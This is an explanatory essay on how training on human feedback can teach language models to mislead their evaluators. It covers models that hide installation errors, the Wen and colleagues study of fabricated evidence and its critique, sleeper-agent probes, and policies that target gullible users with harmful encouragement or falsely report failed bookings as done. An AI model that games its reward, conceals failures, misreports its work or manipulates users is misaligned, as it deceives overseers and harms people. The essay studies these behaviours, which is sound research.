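This threshold doesn't depend on the chance of success, since discarding errors makes no difference to a successful installation. If r is 1, the evaluator must be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before honesty is the better strategy. The threshold drops to 50% at r = 5 and to 20% at r = 20. If the evaluator doesn't mind concealment at all, hiding errors is the better strategy at any level of suspicion short of certainty.

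The table gives the average returns in two cases, both with r = 1.

| What the policy does after installing the driver | True return, p = 0.5 | Apparent return, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | True return, p = 0.1 | Apparent return, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

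When CUDA installs correctly half the time and the evaluator is 50% suspicious, discarding errors looks best to the evaluator, although normal logging is actually better. RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides its failures, and the evaluator overestimates that policy's work by 1.5 points on average. Lang and colleagues trained simulated policies across a range of r and h values, and the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

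### When suspicion backfires

A more suspicious evaluator doesn't always lead to a better policy. In the second case, CUDA installs correctly only 10% of the time, so the policy should stop after the driver. But the evaluator is now 90% sure that a log with nothing about CUDA conceals a failure, so it rates stopping very poorly. RLHF therefore selects a policy that attempts the installation with full logging, even though it will probably fail, because the full log at least shows that nothing is hidden. This behavior, called overjustification, loses 3.5 points.

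Making the evaluator more trusting would not solve this problem, because when p is below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy. Stopping is best in that case, but discarding errors always looks better to the evaluator. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, and the evaluator can see the occasional success.

In another example, the policy produces needless logs. It has installed Python and may go on to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log shows an error message if the installation fails and nothing if it succeeds. A "verbose" setting also records successes, in a long report the evaluator would rather not read. Suppose success adds 5 points, failure subtracts 1, the long report subtracts 1, and half of all attempts succeed. The default setting then averages 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 points, the verbose setting averages 1.5, and skipping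 NumPy scores 0.

Let t be the probability the evaluator assigns to a successful installation when the log is silent. Skipping NumPy always produces a silent log, so it looks worth 5t to the evaluator. The verbose setting looks worth 1.5, which is its true value. The two look equally good at t = 0.3, so the evaluator gets long, unwanted logs when t is lower and no NumPy when t is higher. The default setting never looks best, because it sometimes produces an error message where skipping NumPy would produce a silent log.

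Filan suggests that overjustification may have an advantage. Developers who worry about what a system is doing, and who want to design a better successor, might accept some loss of efficiency to be well informed. The model leaves out this benefit because it includes only the return from the task itself.

### Correcting for what the evaluator saw

If the problem is that the learning algorithm treats a judgment of the log as a judgment of the work, developers could build the evaluator's limited view into the algorithm. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Their corrected method looks for rewards that, when averaged over those beliefs, explain the evaluator's choices. They compared it with ordinary RLHF in four cases, two from each installation example. Ordinary RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four, and the corrected method found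 the optimal one in three.

In the fourth case, with the 50% chance of success and the 50% suspicious evaluator, the corrected method still produced a policy that hid errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the policy discards error messages, so the evaluator's choices depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks them equally likely, rewards of 10 for each explain the choices perfectly, but so do rewards of 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors discarded. A policy trained on the second pair is strongly rewarded for discarding errors, and further comparisons can't show that the rewards are wrong.

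Lang and colleagues call the range of such alternatives the *ambiguity*. If B is the table of the evaluator's beliefs and Γ is the rule that adds up rewards into returns, the ambiguity is

ker B ∩ im Γ.

The ambiguity is the set of changes to the returns that average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible log (ker B) and that some assignment of rewards could produce (im Γ). In the NumPy example, the set contains only zero. The evaluator can't tell a quiet success from a skipped installation, but the value of skipping can be worked out from other logs, and the value of a quiet success follows by subtraction. This isn't possible in the CUDA example. One of the three successes came from that example despite the ambiguity, which the researchers attribute to luck. They also construct a case in which rewards that fit the choices perfectly lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF.

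When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But those beliefs still have to be specified, and nobody can write down a person's probabilities for every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces them with beliefs about *features*, such as whether the robot in OpenAI's 2017 demonstration had grasped the object. Developers who knew what the raters believed could then have attributed the raters' approval to grasping instead of to the pose. The approach also covers raters who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone who reads a whole mathematical proof without being able to tell whether it is correct.

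Ambiguity can remain here too, unless the rater's beliefs vary enough across pieces of evidence to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. The developers don't need the rater's exact list of features, as long as a linear translation connects their own list to it. Lang and Forré propose taking such a list from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this. According to *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), methods that model an evaluator's beliefs depend on task-specific correct answers or measurable beliefs, which limits their use in open-ended interactions.

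### A rater without memory

The original model greatly simplifies the rater. Its rater averages over complete sequences of events, which people don't do, and errs only in the way the choice formula allows. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The evidence in their model also depends only on the state of the environment, so the model leaves out policies that tell the evaluator how the work went, as language models constantly do.

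The rater is also a fixed evaluator, without memory or moods, so the hundredth silent log arouses exactly as much suspicion as the first.

Lang and colleagues also analyse the opposite extreme, a rater who knows the exact policy and updates correctly on the evidence. For this rater, J_obs(π) = J(π). If the policy always tries to install CUDA and discards errors, the rater knows that a silent log means the installation failed, not that the policy stopped early, and values that log at −5 points when r is 1. If half the attempts succeed, the apparent return is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which equals the true return. Normal logging earns 3.5, so hiding errors no longer gives the higher apparent return. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and note that such a rater could assess a policy without looking at any evidence.

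### Persuading a rater who updates correctly

A rater who is right on average can still be steered, because approval is a yes-or-no decision. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge, and the same numbers can be applied to a rater. Suppose 30% of a policy's computer programs are correct, and the rater approves any program with at least a 50% chance of being correct. Without further evidence, the rater approves none. If the policy attached the results of a perfect test, the rater would approve 30%.

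The policy can do better with a weaker test. Out of 100 programs, this test passes all 30 right ones and 30 of the 70 wrong ones. A program that passes has a 50% chance of being right, so the rater approves all 60 that pass. The rater knows how weak the test is and judges the odds correctly every time, but the test has not made the rater's verdicts more accurate. Following it gives 30 correct approvals and 40 correct rejections, for a total of 70 correct verdicts, and rejecting everything would have given the same total.

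The policy can't win approval for more than 60% of the programs here, whatever evidence it selects. If the rater updates correctly, their beliefs must average out to the true share of right programs (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Since each approval needs a belief of at least 0.5, at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of the programs can be approved. The limit disappears if the rater keeps treating a pass as a 50% chance that the program is right, whatever the test. The policy could then use a test that every program passes and win approval for all 100.

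The calculation assumes that the sender of the evidence commits to a rule for disclosing it, and that the receiver knows the rule. If the policy could label any program "passed" after seeing the result, it would gain by labelling them all. A program labelled "passed" would then have only a 30% chance of being correct, and the rater would reject everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow give real cases where commitment is plausible, such as medical trials that researchers must register before they enrol patients, and schools that choose a coarse grading scale. They also prove that a sender can never gain more without commitment than with it, so 60% is an upper limit with or without commitment.

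A policy with frozen weights (its learned parameters) fits this description in part. The weights fix how likely it is to give each answer to each prompt, including how often it leaves out a failed test or invents a successful one. The policy can't change these probabilities when a rater becomes suspicious. But the description also requires the rater to know them, and most people have little idea how selectively a language model reports its work. A company could find out by auditing a large sample of the model's reports. The description fits less well during training, when the weights keep changing and an audit soon goes out of date. And if the raters' beliefs stay fixed, nothing in training would hold the figure at 60%.

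### When hiding information helps

In the cases so far, whoever withheld evidence gained at the evaluator's expense. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever hide anything. They extend the assistance game to a world that neither player sees completely. An action *interferes with observations* if it gives the human less information than another action that has the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward.

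In one of their examples, an assistant again installs CUDA, with a 50% chance of success, on a machine where logging is off. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the human does nothing. With a log, the human runs it only if the installation succeeded, and both players gain half a point on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on and keeps errors in the log, whereas RLHF could favour discarding them.

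But a helpful assistant may also hide information. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the other software on the machine. If it can't send a message, its best strategy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The human sees fewer versions but makes a better choice, and a human who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the short list than from the full one. Discarding an error message also hides information, but it doesn't leave the human better off. Someone who catches a model leaving out information therefore can't conclude from this alone that it is manipulating its evaluator.

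Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can freely tell the human what it knows, it no longer needs to interfere in this way. They doubt this fully solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. They also show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities about the world even when the assistant interferes. The human becomes less certain but isn't systematically wrong, which is why Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception".

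The assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. In another example, it disguises one of two similar computers as a different type, so that the human's choice between them reveals a preference the assistant will need to know later. The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if the human can state the preference directly.

Human error can also give the assistant a reason to withhold information. Suppose that one of two settings for a command is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. The human can learn which setting is better from a short summary, or also learn by how much from a long manual. People in this model make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the summary, the human acts on the average advantage of 4 points, chooses correctly about 98% of the time and earns 3.93 points on average. With the manual,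 the human chooses correctly only 73% of the time when the advantage is 1 point, and the average falls to 3.86, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual.

Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulated choice among five products, each with one quality the human could see and another that only the assistant might see. The assistant could communicate only by hiding products. When it had no private information, each product it hid reduced the average payoff. It gained more by hiding products when it knew more, although hiding too many wasted what the human knew. When the simulated human chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and so made the choice itself.

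## Measuring whether training makes people worse at spotting errors

Designers set the beliefs of the simulated raters in these models. To find out whether training makes real people worse at spotting errors, researchers have to show people a model's answers from before and after training and compare their verdicts with the truth. Wen and colleagues did this in the best-known human study of the effect, which used about 150 hours of human evaluation and appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. A later examination of the study's code found faults that undermine much of the reading half and do less damage to the programming half.

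### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task uses QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four choices, the right one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes. The policy had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task uses APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests.

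Both policies had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on 531 sample answers with arguments for reading, and DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 correct solutions for programming. They then ran reinforcement learning on 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming problems.

Two versions of the reading policy went through this training, each with its own reward model. The *task-specific* reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The *general* one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. The programming policy got its reward from the grader that runs the two simplest tests.

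### The raters and their pay

The 35 reading raters came from the freelancing site Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Wen and colleagues first hired 45 people, gave each ten practice arguments, and dropped those who were often wrong or who agreed with whatever the model argued. The ten programming raters were students of computer science or electronic engineering, chosen from 20 after a similar trial. This selection should have left raters who were harder to fool than an ordinary crowd.

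Raters on the reading task had three minutes per question and could see the story while they answered. Raters on the programming task had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The interface blocked copying to keep them from pasting the code into ChatGPT.

Raters gave their confidence that the answer was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so a rating of 50%, or "unsure", counted as rejection. Programming raters earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict at 75% confidence and $2 for "unsure". A wrong verdict earned $2 at 75% confidence and $1 at full confidence.

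A rater who thinks a program is 60% likely to be right can expect to earn $5.80 by claiming certainty (0.6 × $9 + 0.4 × $1), $3.20 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by admitting doubt. Even at 50%, the same three answers earn $5, $3, and $2 on average, so a rater maximizes expected pay by never expressing doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

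The researchers drew 250 questions for each task and collected raters' verdicts on the model's answers from before and after training. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had written an answer. Both versions were right on 100 of the questions, both were wrong on another 100, and only one was right on the remaining 50. The researchers then reweighted the results to match the natural mix of these cases.

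### What changed after training

The error rate in the table is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate covers only questions that both policies got wrong.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Accuracy | barely changed | down 1.8 points | barely changed |
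| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In every setting, people approved more answers after training, although the policy had hardly improved. With the task-specific reward, they ended up wrong more than half the time.

The totals also reveal which answers gained the extra approval. Every wrong verdict either approves a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Adding the error rate to the approval rate therefore counts each approved wrong answer twice and each right answer once, so

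change in approved wrong answers = (change in error + change in approval − change in accuracy) / 2.

With the general reward, approved wrong answers rose by (7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points. Total approval rose by 9.4 points, so approved right answers rose by only 0.1. The programming figures give nearly the same split if accuracy did not change. With the task-specific reward, again assuming constant accuracy, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved right answers fell by 4.8, so training also made those raters worse at recognising good answers.

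Chance is unlikely to explain increases this large. The balanced sample should contain about 100 questions that both policies got wrong. With one verdict on each answer, chance would typically shift the difference between two false positive rates by about 7 points, and the observed increases are between 18 and 24 points.

### How wrong answers got past the raters

Wen and colleagues read the raters' explanations to see what had persuaded them. The reading policy invented evidence both before and after training, but the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training and looked authoritative afterwards. In a question about open-access publishing, the trained policy supported a wrong answer with made-up economic figures, and a rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In a question about a science-fiction story with robots called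 Belphins, it argued that the robots were aliens and cited real lines from the story that seemed to support this.

The trained policy was also more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which revealed the error. Consistency is part of ordinary good writing and would help a correct answer just as much, but raters who had treated inconsistency as a sign of error could no longer rely on it.

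In programming, the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained policy's could pass all three to five tests. In one pair, the rater recognized the starting policy's program as wrong, though it passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but approved the trained policy's, which passed only 26.8%. The trained policy's code was also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branches, so raters stopped reading it and relied on their tests. It also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

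Rewarded habits are enough to explain these examples, because a habit of handling simple cases would satisfy both the grader and the raters. The policy may have learned to predict the tests people write, as Wen and colleagues suggest, but it didn't need to.

The programming figures have another possible explanation. A program that fails one of 34 tests counts as wrong, just like one that fails them all. If training made wrong programs more nearly correct, raters would approve more of them without any trickery. The pair above is evidence against this explanation, but in another pair the starting policy's program passed no tests and the trained policy's passed 26.8%. Comparing programs that fail the same share of tests would separate the two effects.

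### Checks on effort and on the reward

Wen and colleagues also looked at each rater separately, because a few easily misled raters could have produced the whole result. The error rate rose for 71% of the reading raters with the task-specific reward, 76% of the reading raters with the general reward, and 90% of the programming raters. Tests of the average change gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The p-value for programming is just below the usual threshold of 0.05 because there were only ten programming raters.

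There is no sign that the raters stopped trying. The programming raters spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained policy's programs, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests, which also differed more from one another. The evidence is weaker for the reading raters, who used the full three minutes for both policies, because their times could not show a difference in effort once everyone reached the limit.

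The most informative check was a training run on the true reward, in which the policy earned reward only for the right answer or for a program that passed every APPS test. Accuracy rose, while human approval rose slightly or fell. On the 160 questions the researchers tested, the false positive rate increased much less than with the original rewards. Raters on the reading task often chose "unsure", because nothing had trained the policy to explain itself well. So reinforcement learning alone does not make wrong answers persuasive, and the effect depends on what is rewarded. But the run could not separate the effect of an ordinary imperfect reward from that of a badly broken one, and the later dispute was about that difference.

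### Unintended and induced misleading

Wen and colleagues present their result as *unintended* misleading, which emerges from standard training. They contrast it with *induced* misleading, which researchers deliberately create to study, by telling a model to deceive people, fine-tuning it on malicious examples, or building a reward that encourages cheating. Findings from induced cases may not carry over to unintended ones, and Wen and colleagues tested this with a method for catching deceptive models.

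The method uses a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had built one for a "sleeper agent", a model they had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They recorded the model's activity on a question such as whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference in activity as a detector. Given one flawed program and one sound program, the detector ranked the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

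Wen and colleagues did little better than guessing on their own trained policy, even after they replaced the simple detector with a small neural network and tried many settings. A sleeper agent switches between two modes, so its internal activity may well differ between them, but a policy that has only learned a habit of writing code that passes simple tests may have no internal sign that a particular program is wrong. One would expect this failure from a policy at the level of rewarded habits, though a probe that looked for something else might have succeeded.

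### Stories too short to answer from

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), written for ICLR's blog-post track. They had planned to extend it using feedback from AI systems instead of people. When they reran the reading task with the general reward model, the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen's team had released also answered B to 88.5% of the questions. Wen's team had not known this. Accuracy near 50% doesn't reveal the problem, because a policy that always answers B will be right about half the time.

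The cause appeared to be the code that prepared the stories, which cut them off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues gave the full and shortened versions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. For about 86 to 88% of the questions, it was not. GPT-4o answered 92 to 95% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so this estimate is probably off by no more than a few points.

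The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two choices and the policy's argument, but none of the story. Such a model can learn which arguments sound right, but it cannot distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. An appendix table in Wen and colleagues' paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so a reader could hardly tell from the table that the two models received different inputs.

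Chandna and colleagues argue that under these conditions the policy could do little except guess and then make the guess persuasive. This is slightly too strong, because they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened story settled the answer *unambiguously*, and a story's opening can make one answer likelier without settling it. Wen and colleagues' training run on the true reward also improved reading accuracy, so if it used the same shortened stories, the policy could still learn something from them. The original reward models, however, could not encourage that learning.

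### What the repaired run shows

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts. They also made the policy reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy's accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The training reward also rose, and the answers became fairly evenly divided between A and B.

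Another run kept the new model and the new instructions but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that had no access to them. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. Chandna and colleagues report that reward hacking nevertheless disappeared, meaning that accuracy no longer fell while the training reward rose. This fits badly with their summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The text was still missing in this run, so the change of model or of instructions must have stopped the decline.

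Under Wen and colleagues' broader definition, a run in which the training reward rises while accuracy stays near chance could still count as reward hacking. The two teams agree on what happens when nobody can check the answers against the story, but disagree about what to call it.

The new instructions also gave the reward model help that most raters lack. They described a system that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word, and they instructed the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. This removes much of the benefit of inventing quotations, one of the tactics that had fooled people in the original study. The repaired run therefore shows that training can go well with a well-informed evaluator, but it is weaker evidence about training on the votes of hurried users.

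More importantly, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They measured accuracy, but the original claim was about whether people can spot the wrong answers that remain. They reason that a policy must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people. But a policy could do that while also becoming more accurate. Suppose the false positive rate in the repaired run had risen as it did in the original, from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would still have fallen, from about 24% (0.51 × 0.467) to about 20% (0.28 × 0.702). Users would be misled less often overall, even though each remaining error would be harder to catch.

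Chandna and colleagues also did not retrain a policy in the other two settings. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same faults, because it was also trained without the stories. The code for the programming task cut off the problem description in 30 to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. But most descriptions were complete, and the grader ran the programs instead of judging how convincing they looked. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming result. That result is now the study's best evidence, although it comes from only ten raters.

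The study's critics think theory and experience with deployed products both show that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead. But they doubt that the study measured how strong those incentives are in a standard pipeline.

### The original team's reply

The original researchers responded in a December 2025 online version of the re-examination. They defend the shortened stories by pointing out that popular training software routinely truncates long inputs. They concede that the leading laboratories may have enough computing power to avoid this, but say that many other companies may not. A team with a small budget could indeed make the same mistake. But a developer training a model to answer questions about stories would want the stories to contain the answers, and a tally of As and Bs would have exposed the problem. The researchers' point therefore supports a warning about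 careless pipelines, but not the paper's description of its pipeline as standard.

They defend the reward model by arguing that real people with limited time cannot check a long text either, and that earlier studies also had judges who could not read the whole story. This is the weakest part of their reply. According to the paper, the task-specific reward model learned from evaluators who were told to do their best without time constraints. The judges in the earlier studies had other aids, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. The raters in the human study could search the story for three minutes, far more than the reward model could do. Evaluators with no access to the source are still worth studying, but researchers should say that this is what they are testing.

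The reply is more convincing on intent. The researchers say that they deliberately built flaws into the reward models but did not prompt the policy to deceive, fine-tune it on deception or reward deception as such. They argue that any reward model fitted to human preferences has flaws, and that using one does not amount to asking for deception. They are right that nobody intended the behaviour, but this does not show that the training conditions were standard. A reward model that cannot detect whether an answer is true can reward little besides persuasiveness. The reading result shows unintended misleading under unusual conditions, which the paper had presented as ordinary.

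The team also observes that intent is a matter of degree and that the effect of details such as truncation deserves study. Few would dispute either point, but studying the second would take a different and narrower paper, about what happens to people's judgment when training hides the evidence from the evaluator.

### Evidence since then

No one appears to have repeated the human study by December 2026, with or without the repairs. The closest later experiments use a language model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy trained in the ordinary way against such a judge learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. The judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate, and the policy's reward rose while its accuracy declined. Wen and colleagues reported the same pattern with human evaluators.

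*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a school arithmetic problem in which a policy worked fluently towards the sum 5 + 8 + 28, gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a larger model accepted the answer. The study also found that in 33 of 42 runs, judge hacking began before the stretch of training in which the policy's accuracy was highest. A policy can thus learn the task and learn to exploit its judge at the same time, so the accuracy gain in the repaired reading run doesn't show what happened to its errors.

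Other work measures misleading language but not whether it fools people, which only a study with human raters can show. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48% over the model before training. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and true but misleading statements.

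### How to run a sound test

Before any rater is involved, researchers need to make sure that the policy and the evaluator can both see enough of the source to tell right answers from wrong ones. They can check the reward model by scoring it against known answers before training starts. If it prefers the right answer only half the time, it cannot teach the policy to be right. To study an evaluator with limited information, researchers can deliberately restrict what it sees and compare the result with a run in which it sees everything. Four runs, combining full or shortened stories for the policy with full or missing stories for the reward model, would separate effects that the existing experiments mix. Each of Chandna and colleagues' runs took eight high-end graphics chips about three days, so the cost is modest for a company, though not for every university group.

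Next, researchers should check for degenerate answers, which ignore the question. They can count how often the policy picks each letter, swap the order of the choices, and replace the story with an unrelated one. If replacing the story doesn't change the answers, the policy isn't using the story. Researchers should run the same checks on the starting model, because the preference for B in the original study existed before reinforcement learning began.

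The human part should keep Wen and colleagues' blinding, in which raters don't know which policy wrote an answer, never see a question twice, and receive answers from both policies in random order. If it asks raters for their confidence, it should change the pay rule. Under a quadratic rule, which reduces the payment by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the truth, raters maximize their expected pay by stating the probability they actually believe. Varying the time limit would also help, because the original study used one limit per task, so we can't tell from it whether a few more minutes would have restored the raters' judgment.

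The comparison of false positive rates should use questions that both policies get wrong. Otherwise, training can seem to make errors more persuasive just by removing the obvious ones. Suppose a policy gets 50 questions wrong, 25 with blatant errors that raters approve 20% of the time and 25 with subtle errors that they approve 60% of the time. The false positive rate is 40%. If training corrects all the blatant errors and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 60%, although no answer has become more convincing. On the 25 questions that both policies get wrong, the rate is 60% before and after training.

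By the usual calculation, this comparison needs about 390 wrong answers from each policy for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, but only about 60 for a rise from 40% to 65%. The original sample was therefore large enough to detect the reported effect but too small to detect a milder one reliably. If a policy is right 72% of the time, both policies can be wrong on at most 28% of the questions, so detecting the milder effect would take about 1,400 questions.

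Finally, the test needs a run trained on the true reward, with the same model, texts and number of steps. If raters become equally bad at spotting that policy's errors, the evaluator's flaws did not cause the decline. The run also shows whether the policy could have learned the task. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* included such runs for two sizes of policy. With the true reward, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge caused its failure to improve when trained on the judge's reward. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, so its flat accuracy with the judge's reward is not evidence that the judge was the cause.

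## Checking whether the model treats different evaluators differently

A general rise in persuasiveness, like the one reported in the disputed human study, requires only a habit that works on nearly everyone. A policy that changes its answers to match what each evaluator rewards is stronger evidence of evaluator modelling.

Suppose that 2% of users rate an answer four points higher if it encourages a bad idea, while the other 98% rate it four points lower. A policy that encourages everyone loses 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 4 = 3.84 points on average, so training should suppress the habit. A policy that encourages only the 2% gains 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 points on average. If harmful encouragement emerges from training on such users, the policy must have learned to tell the two groups apart.

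To compare evaluators fairly, researchers can give the policy the same question twice and change only what they tell it about the person who will judge the answer. Otherwise, differences in the answers may come from different people asking different things. Researchers should run the same test on the model from before reward training, since pretrained models already adjust their tone to the reader. Much of this adjustment is harmless, just as a good doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a child. It is worrying when the model gives evaluators what they reward at the expense of what they need.

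A policy usually has more information about users than about paid raters. A user writes the prompt, may have a stored profile, and then gives the answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A paid rater usually judges an answer to someone else's prompt, which reveals nothing about the rater. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the policy can then exploit only weaknesses common to raters in general. The exception is a rater who talks to the model before judging it and reveals something about themselves in the conversation.

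### A rise that one habit can explain

*Machine Bullshit*, which recorded a large increase in top ratings after training, also measured how often the model made false claims. The model, a shopping assistant built on Meta's Llama-3-8b, had the specifications of three products, while the shopper saw only their prices. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted.

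| The cheapest product | Assistant claims it has the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Specification doesn't mention it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probabilities it assigned to the answers as its beliefs. Its claims to shoppers followed those beliefs much less closely after training, so they concluded that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. Its true but misleading statements also became more harmful. The loss associated with them rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 afterwards, on a scale where the best purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1.

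The study calls the training RLHF, but it used no human feedback. The trained models came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger Llama model played the shopper and chose between answers. Another language model then checked the trained models' answers for misleading language. The group compared this judge with people in two studies of 1,200 and 300 participants. The judge matched the majority verdict 70 to 90% of the time, but the participants barely agreed with one another, with agreement scores between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

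A single habit of claiming that a product has whatever the shopper asks for would produce most of the increase in false claims. All the simulated shoppers wanted the feature and gave their ratings before they could use the product, so the policy had little incentive to treat them differently. The experiment doesn't show whether the policy would have been more careful with a shopper who could check the manual.

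### Targeting two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues trained their policy on users who differed from one another. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the policy towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

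At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, and the policy learned to behave badly in four settings. It encouraged users of a therapy chatbot to take drugs or steal. It told customers that failed bookings had gone through, since they couldn't see the error message. It left out the risks when people asked whether to try something harmful, and it agreed with extreme political opinions.

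The therapy setting then tested whether the policy would treat users differently. Some users were *gameable*, meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people, who gave sounder feedback. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. When two prompts differed only in the user's character traits, the trained model encouraged one user and not the other.

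The word "gullible" might have made this too easy, so the researchers tried other cues, with half the users gameable:

- When the only difference between the profiles was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, the policy learned to target the users who liked red. It learned this faster than with the original profiles, perhaps because a description of someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful.
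- When there were no profiles and the opening messages differed only subtly, the policy struggled to tell the users apart in a single exchange but had no trouble with two.
- When the opening messages were identical, the policy could learn about the user only from the replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

Liking red has nothing to do with being gullible, so the policy could only have learned the connection from the ratings. This is the middle of the three levels of play, which requires only two habits and a cue. The case with identical openings is more demanding because the policy had to draw out the cue itself, but a habit of responding to certain replies could still explain the result. To show that the policy acts on a belief, researchers would have to tell it that a particular user who likes red rewards honest advice,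 and see whether it stops encouraging that user.

When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason before it answered, it nearly always defended harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The model showed a willingness to manipulate people for their supposed benefit, but the researchers drew no firm conclusion about its intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

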